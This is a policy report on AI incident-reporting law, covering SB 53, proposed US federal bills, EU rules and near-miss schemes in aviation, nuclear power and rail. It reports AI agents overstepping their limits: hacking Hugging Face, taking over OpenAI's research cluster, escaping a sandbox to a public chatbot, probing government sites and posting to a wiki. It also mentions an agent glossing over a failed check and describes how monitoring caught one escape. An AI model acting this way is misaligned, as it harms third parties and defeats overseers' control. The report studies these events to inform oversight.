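OpenAI would have discovered the agents' behaviour even if the agents had never accessed Hugging Face, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. It is less certain that OpenAI would have told anyone, and its conduct during 2026 provides evidence both ways.

The warnings of May and June are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They involved much the same behaviour in the same research environment, but came before the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of them only on 26 August, three months after the first, in a report about the later intrusion. The company did not understand at the time what its staff had seen, so the delay need not have been due to secrecy, but outsiders were uninformed either way.

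The German-language wiki episode reflects worse on OpenAI. Its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). TechRadar reported that OpenAI described the case as misalignment similar to the Hugging Face breach and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised to publish a framework. The researchers could do their work only because the agents had written to a public site that kept its history, and they could not have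 examined an equally long record on a company's internal network.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published the day before its statement on Hugging Face, is better evidence for voluntary disclosure. It describes failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, and that emerged during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model when they emerged. In one case, KQED recounts, the model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. No law or angry victim forced OpenAI to describe this, but the company chose when to do so and what to include. By the time outsiders read about it, OpenAI had built new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

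If the July agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, a post of that kind would perhaps have been the most likely outcome. The outside review and the long technical report seem much less likely in that case, because they followed an attack on another company and weeks of public attention.

### The September pause

Two months later, OpenAI had a near-miss with no apparent outside victim. On 20 September, one of its agents was training on a search task that should have used only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable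 models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

The public learned of the incident and the pause from a document OpenAI published on 25 September, five days after the event. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Nobody was hurt, and getting through a gap in a filter is not obviously deception, let alone deception that demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe.

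Yet a regulator would want to know how the incident affected OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training run was safe enough to proceed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this argument rested on two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false and the second held. An official who had relied on the safety case could have learned both facts from OpenAI's document, but not from the short statement that SB 53 prescribes.

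This is the strongest example of voluntary disclosure from the period, though hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. In one, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In the other, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI had warned the agencies. The AI evaluator Transluce also reported that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The September near-miss became public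 in five days, while the summer's incidents took weeks or months, and an outside evaluator revealed part of the story.

### What other developers found when they looked

In July KQED observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies did not mean they had none. Within weeks Meta, as well as Anthropic, said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported.

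Anthropic's disclosure is the more informative one because it includes the number of runs reviewed. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents. They occurred in tests with an outside partner, where a configuration error let the models reach the internet. Two companies were affected, and neither had noticed until Anthropic told them.

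Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This is a poor estimate of how often models escape in general, because it covers one developer and one kind of test and counts only what the review detected. But a large developer can perform that many runs in its ordinary work, so a rare failure can still happen several times. Outside victims may not notice an intrusion, either. Hugging Face used AI to watch its systems for intruders, but the companies in Anthropic's case noticed nothing and would have had nothing to disclose if Anthropic had not looked.

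In August OpenAI also described incidents during evaluations that other organisations had run on its models. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. The testers had not specified how the model was allowed to use its internet access, and the institute thinks this may have contributed. Cases like this are a reason to be cautious when counting "escapes", because some partly reflect unclear instructions.

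These disclosures show that the public record before July was badly incomplete and that it grew when companies searched for problems, but nobody can calculate the number of unreported incidents from them. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have searched its logs. A reporting duty distinguishes these cases only if it also requires developers to search.

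### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California on LinkedIn to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and improve cybersecurity throughout development.

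OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" improves on SB 53 because it would include some near-misses. Limiting the definition to third parties would exclude many others, as a comparison with the year's events suggests.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53 | Within OpenAI's proposed definition |
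|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| Unauthorised communication and internet access in May | Probably not | Unclear |
| Agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster in July | Arguable | Probably not, because the network was OpenAI's own |
| Posts on the German-language wiki | Probably not | Probably not, because the site was public |
| Escape to a public chatbot in September | Probably not | Probably not |
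| Theft of model weights that has hurt nobody | No | No, because people and not a model did it |

On a research-led path, the row about the research cluster matters most. A model that gains control of its developer's research computers may be more alarming than one that steals files from another company, and OpenAI's wording would not cover the first case. The proposal also centres on monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reads it as asking for rules that go beyond reporting. Monitoring would address the failure of May and June, when OpenAI's safeguards did not cover the relevant evaluations, but it would not by itself give the state any information.

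Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports a cynical interpretation from Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who said that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors, so OpenAI might be protecting its lead. OpenAI has said that its own new controls caused great cost and delay. The objection has some force against mandatory security and monitoring, which need staff and computing power, but very little against a duty to send the state a short notice, which a small developer could write in an afternoon.

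Senator Wiener's position changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but that the work wasn't finished. Neither he nor Governor Newsom had responded publicly to OpenAI's proposal by 24 August, when Constantin wrote that the legislative session was almost over. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by 9 September Wiener was calling the choice of a narrower law a mistake and thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047.

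No amendment to the four kinds of incident seems to have followed. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. They covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats. The bills might produce more information about developers, but they do not add a new trigger for incident reports. In November Ziosi and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

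### Did voluntary disclosure work?

A defender of the existing law could point out that OpenAI gave the public more than any current statute would have required. The company named its models within two days of the alert on its network. It corrected and extended its description of the incident, told the owners of other affected accounts, and eventually published a 37-page technical report. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they produced 91 pages of their own. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A compulsory reporting form might have added only paperwork, and fear of penalties might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about what its engineers could publish.

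Much of this is right. SB 53's form requires so little information that OpenAI's first statement already told the public far more. But OpenAI made that statement five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Staying silent then would have meant concealing its role in a possible criminal investigation. Cases where OpenAI faced less pressure are a better test. They include a prompt disclosure in September, a wiki episode that OpenAI kept to itself until outsiders published it, and early warnings that emerged after three months.

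According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the staff observations in May, the decision in June to let the evaluation continue, or most of the week in which agents worked their way through OpenAI's own network. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the omitted events, which bear most directly on how management responded.

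A purely voluntary system also rewards companies for staying silent. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. By the time OpenAI's technical report appeared, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. A competitor that kept quiet about a similar incident would have faced none of this. If every developer had to report the same events, disclosure would no longer single a company out, and the authorities could compare failures across developers.

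## Federal bills and European rules that reach incidents without harm

Several proposals in Congress would require developers to report incidents that have harmed no one, which SB 53 mostly does not require. None of them is law as of December 2026. Some would cancel SB 53's reporting duty, while others would leave it in place. The European Union already has binding rules on serious AI incidents, but it wrote them mainly for models on the market.

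### Why a near-miss trigger is hard to write

Reporting triggers based on harm, like most of those in SB 53, are easy to apply, but the reports come too late to serve as warnings. Triggers based on the model's conduct could work earlier, but they run into the same circularity as SB 53's deception clause. Suppose engineers find that a training agent has an open connection to an outside server. A firewall may have failed, an intruder may have got in, or the agent may have found a way out. Only the last is clearly a loss of control, and the engineers may need weeks to establish which happened. If the law requires a report of "loss of control", the company can wait until it knows the cause, whereas a law covering any unauthorised connection from a training environment would require a report at once.

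Arnold and Llerena would still treat loss of control or deception as enough to justify a report, but would no longer require either one. They propose requiring reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three candidates: unexpected information, information that indicates advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and evidence that safety or security measures have failed.

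Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a developer's containment is unreliable. An agent has a 50% chance of escaping in a given month if containment is unreliable, and a 1% chance if it is reliable. After one escape, the officials should raise their estimate from 10% to about 85%, so the escape is worth reporting even though it hurt nobody. Suppose instead they learn that a coding agent glossed over a failed check, which would happen in 99% of months at an unreliable developer and 95% at a reliable one. Their estimate should barely move, so the failed check isn't worth reporting.

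The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to judge what would surprise outsiders, and it can always claim it expected the result. Courts would also struggle to fine a company under such an open-ended standard. Arnold and Llerena therefore want to give an agency narrow power to list reportable events and revise the list, since an event that is alarming this year may be well understood next year.

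### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to that approach. Its text is dated 23 June 2026, almost three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers would have to report:

1. behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
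2. unauthorised access to model weights, theft or a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
3. capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that poses serious risks;
4. evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for national security or public safety;
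5. capabilities that could materially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, again at a level that poses serious risks;
6. near-misses, in which one of these things was reasonably likely and would have been seriously dangerous, but something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it;
7. anything else that the Commerce Department adds by regulation.

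The fourth item would make research-led progress itself reportable, and no state law has a similar requirement. But the words "when unprompted" may defeat its purpose. Researchers normally tell a model what to work on, so a model that doubled the speed of a company's research under their direction might never count as acting unprompted. Deleting those two words would solve this.

The sixth item is narrower than the usual idea of a near-miss, because it excludes dangers that the developer's safeguards stopped. It would not cover the September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent. The first item would cover that incident, because the agent had got around a network restriction.

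The bill also avoids SB 53's fixed computing threshold. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set thresholds based on capability or other measures, and could keep highly capable models covered even as training becomes cheaper. The definition of a covered model does not depend on release. However, it requires that a model be "designated by the Secretary", and if that meant naming each model individually, the department could not designate an internal model it did not know about. The regulations would need to automatically cover every model that meets the thresholds.

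A developer would have seven days to report from when it knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, and less time if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Commerce Department would then have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving an urgent report and within 30 days of receiving any other. Reports would have to include the date of discovery, known causes and failed safeguards, with updates on the developer's response, whereas SB 53 requires only a short statement.

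In return, nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate that developer. Governments could still respond to a danger, enforce the reporting duty itself, and hold the company liable on evidence obtained independently. Failing to report could cost a company up to $2 million a day.

Under this bill, the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June would have had to be reported by 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if the on-call staff's knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI could have invoked the bill's exception for behaviour that a test is designed to elicit, since hacking tests are designed to elicit unauthorised access. But this test was meant to elicit attacks on assigned targets, and the exception does not apply if the behaviour indicates how the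 model would act in deployment.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm but left out deception.

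On 23 July the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but drops the requirement that someone be hurt for two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. It restores deception with all five of SB 53's conditions attached.

The developer would therefore have to report the stolen weights that SB 53 misses, within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that the theft occurred. Whether escapes must be reported is less certain, because the bill does not define loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post by a writer who is not a lawyer, reads it as covering any escape from a test sandbox, which would include both the July takeover of OpenAI's research cluster and the September escape.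 A company could reply that it never lost control of an agent whose run it stopped soon after an alert, so the bill would be much stronger if it defined loss of control by observable facts, such as a model acting outside the systems it has permission to use.

The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it covers models that never leave the company. The government could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though officials must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason one might want to lower it.

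Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The form would initially require almost as little information as California's. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but could not add new kinds of incident, a power that Arnold and Llerena consider essential.

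An unexpected jump in capability would not be a critical safety incident, but the government could still learn of it through outside assessors. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire these assessors. An assessor who concluded that "emergent model capabilities" or other new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The government could learn about a powerful internal model this way, but only if the assessor knew of the jump and thought it changed the conclusion.

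Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and narrower bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill's central requirement, as Transformer describes it, is that developers get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a rule lets the government closely examine models that companies want to sell, but cannot by itself reveal a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

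The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking comments on the forthcoming text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes mandatory incident reporting but gives no trigger, deadline or recipient. Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", so it would be odd if the trigger excluded such events. Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

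Other bills deal with one part of the problem:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require incident reports from top AI companies, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.
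- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.
- A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include loss of control and "scheming behavior". However, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* shows that the term is there to guide a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would estimate how likely such incidents are.

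The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the most relevant of these to research-led progress. A jump in research speed is more a trend than an event, and an office that measures it regularly does not have to wait for a company to decide that a threshold has been crossed.

### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

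This is still a harm trigger, though a much lower one than SB 53's. One death is enough, and the property damage need not approach $1 billion. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance, extends it to some events without physical harm. Its deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
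- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also commit to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports should analyse the root cause and include any near-misses connected with the incident. A near-miss that never leads to a serious incident does not need a separate report.

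An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. It is much less clear whether the rules cover a purely internal model. The Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also suggests excluding models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

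The unreleased model in the July intrusion was a research prototype, so it was probably outside the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, which could have given the AI Office a separate basis for requiring a report. If the prototype had acted alone, a European duty to report would have been hard to establish. The Code is more useful for a model that will eventually go on sale, because it covers risks throughout development. A jump in such a model's capability would not be a serious incident, but if it undermines the developer's stated reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the developer may have to update the risk report it gives the AI Office.

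Information from Europe could also help American officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with other governments under suitable agreements.

### How the measures handle two test cases

SB 53 might cover an incident in which agents break out of a sandbox and take over a developer's own research cluster without touching anyone else's systems, but not one in which a new internal model turns out to be far better at hacking than its developer expected.

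| Measure | Trigger without harm | Deadline and recipient | Models used only internally | Takeover of the research cluster | Jump in hacking skill | Displaces SB 53's reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Evasion or deception, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near-misses | 7 days, Commerce Department | Covered if they meet the department's thresholds | Reportable | Reportable | No |
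| Great American AI Act draft | Critical safety incidents, without deception | CAISI | Probably covered | Probably reportable | Probably not | Yes, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Access to weights, loss of control, some deception | 72 hours, Commerce Department | Covered above 10^26 operations | Probably reportable | Only through an outside assessor | Yes; the later revision would not displace stronger state laws |
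| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, if the state law is stronger |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, AI Office | Doubtful if the developer never plans to sell the model | Only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | No, though the risk report may need an update | Does not apply |

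Moran's bill does best in both cases, but its capability triggers have a gap. The duty begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a model has a dangerous capability, so a company that never tests a model for hacking skill may have nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for risks, and they recommend minimum requirements for risk assessment, which the bill does not include.

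### Would broad triggers produce too many reports?

Moran's first trigger has no threshold for seriousness, so it is the most likely to overwhelm the agency. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and the agent tries to get around a restriction in one of every 1,000. On a literal reading, the company would have to send the Commerce Department 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Most of these reports would describe an agent trying to open a file it had no permission to read.

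Escapes onto the internet are much rarer. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 test runs found three. Even if every developer had a similar number, an official could read all the reports. The objection is therefore much stronger against a trigger based on any attempt to evade control than against one based on a model actually leaving its permitted environment or an outsider stealing its weights.

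The FRONTIER Act's triggers mostly reflect this difference, since the act removes the harm condition for events that should be rare and keeps a high threshold for deception. But it repeats the overbroad wording on "unauthorized access" to weights from the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

Agencies can also reduce the volume of reports without ignoring minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, and asking for only a simple notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, with the details to follow. A developer could then report its agents' minor evasions as a monthly total and an escape individually. A sudden rise in the monthly total might also be valuable information. Moran's bill instructs the Commerce Department to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, which would give the department some room to adopt these measures.

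However, these details take time to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the difficulty of defining a critical AI incident with that of defining a reportable incident under the US cyber incident reporting law. Congress passed that law in 2022 and left much of the definition to the government's cybersecurity agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. A statute that named a few unmistakable events and left only the difficult cases to regulation could start working sooner.

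### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the override could reach all three states' laws.

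The July FRONTIER Act was narrower in subject but had no expiry date. It would have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. California could have argued that SB 53's obligations were not new because they were already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

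The sponsors' main argument, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), is that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. This argument has some merit, because filing three slightly different forms with three states would distract a developer from containing an escape. On incident reporting alone, the July bill would also have improved on the laws it replaced. It covered stolen weights and loss of control without harm, and its deadline was much shorter than California's.

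Critics object to states losing the power to do more. Bullock, a colleague of Arnold and Llerena at LawAI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its override of state law meant it would do more harm than good as written. Conservatives also objected, with Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling the override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for its override and for giving whistleblowers no route to report violations.

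The opponents have the better argument on incident reporting, because an override isn't needed to prevent duplicate filing. All three state laws already have a way to accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own. Congress could pass a stronger duty and rely on those provisions. If the federal duty turned out to be weak, or officials failed to enforce it, the state laws would still apply.

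The July bill lacked that fallback, so for up to six months a developer might not have had to report a critical safety incident to either the state or the Under Secretary. The bill's ban on state reporting duties had no delayed start, but the Under Secretary had 180 days to set up the system for receiving federal reports.

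## What near-miss reporting has achieved in aviation and other industries

Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act both assume that reports of events that hurt nobody can help prevent disasters. The idea comes from older industries, and the best-known example is in aviation. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on hospitals, sets out the idea's premises: many near-misses usually precede a harmful event and share its causes, and the people who witness them can describe conditions nobody else would know about.

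### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

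The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. It works as follows:

1. Anyone can report something that seemed unsafe, and nobody has to. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports in February 2026. The rest came mainly from private pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.
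2. The report goes to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.
3. A safety analyst reads the report and removes anything that could identify the reporter.
4. If the report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
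5. NASA puts the most useful reports in a public database and publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days, has had no violation in the previous five years, and did not break the rule deliberately or through incompetence.

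NASA's aviation incident reporting system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, one for every 246 reports, so most reports are useful mainly for the patterns they form with others. NASA credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. It also says the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable".

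### Compulsory reports and private exchange in nuclear power

The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had written a warning after the first event, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

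Since the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required nuclear plants to send it written reports on a long list of events, normally within 60 days, and to telephone within hours about the more urgent ones. Plants must report these events even if they caused no harm. For example, they must report any condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. The written report has to cover causes, safety consequences, corrective actions and similar past events at the plant, and the NRC publishes it.

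The NRC also estimates how close an event came to disaster, using engineering models of how one failure leads to another. It treats an event as an accident precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million. Under SB 53's deception clause, AI developers have to make a comparable judgement about catastrophic risk, but nobody has a risk model that could quantify it.

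Nuclear plant operators also exchange information privately. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which analyses events at its members' plants and shares the lessons with the others. Its teams then visit plants to check whether they have applied those lessons. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, so members can be more candid with it than in a public report.

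### A cyber reporting law still waiting for its definitions

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting an incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment. But these duties cannot take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes defining who must report and which incidents count.

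CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to a security executive cited in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). An incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of data or service, seriously affected safety, significantly disrupted operations or came through a significant compromise of a third party. At public meetings in June 2026, several participants warned that the rule would inundate CISA with low-value reports, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). CISA repeatedly asked the critics for better wording but did not commit to any changes.

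CISA had planned the meetings for March and April but postponed them because its parent department's funding lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It had already missed its legal deadline for the rule, and it then missed targets in May and September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, when Mascellino reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

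Much of the argument over CIRCIA concerns which organisations it covers and how it overlaps with other federal rules. An AI law could avoid part of this dispute because it would cover few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI labs. Defining a reportable incident would be just as hard, however. CISA's proposed criteria also depend mostly on actual damage, so even a finished rule would probably bring in few reports of near-misses.

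### Does near-miss reporting reduce accidents?

Flying on US airlines has become far safer since ASRS began in 1976, but this correlation doesn't show that ASRS caused the improvement. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and training, radar and engines improved over the same decades. ASRS opened nationwide all at once, so there was no group of US airlines without it to use as a comparison.

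Railroads provide better evidence. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adapted the aviation model into a Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in which workers report to a neutral third party and a team from management, unions and the FRA proposes fixes. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the system at four railroads for about five years each. The study was quasi-experimental. The researchers compared outcomes before and after the system was introduced, and at two sites also against comparison areas, but they did not assign railroads to the system at random.

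| Site | Measure | Before, or in months of low use | After, or in months of high use | Change | Comparison areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human factors per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9%, not significant |
| 2 | Derailments per month at switches a previous train had damaged | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not significant | None |
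| 4 | Derailments from human factors per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41%, not significant | −39% |

Derailments fell by the same percentage at Sites 1 and 4. At Site 4, however, they fell by almost as much in the areas where the scheme did not operate, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that the scheme had no effect at that site. Without this comparison, the two sites would look equally successful. Site 4 also had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Some of its workers seem to have filed reports mainly to get immunity and to have left out the details that might have prevented a repeat.

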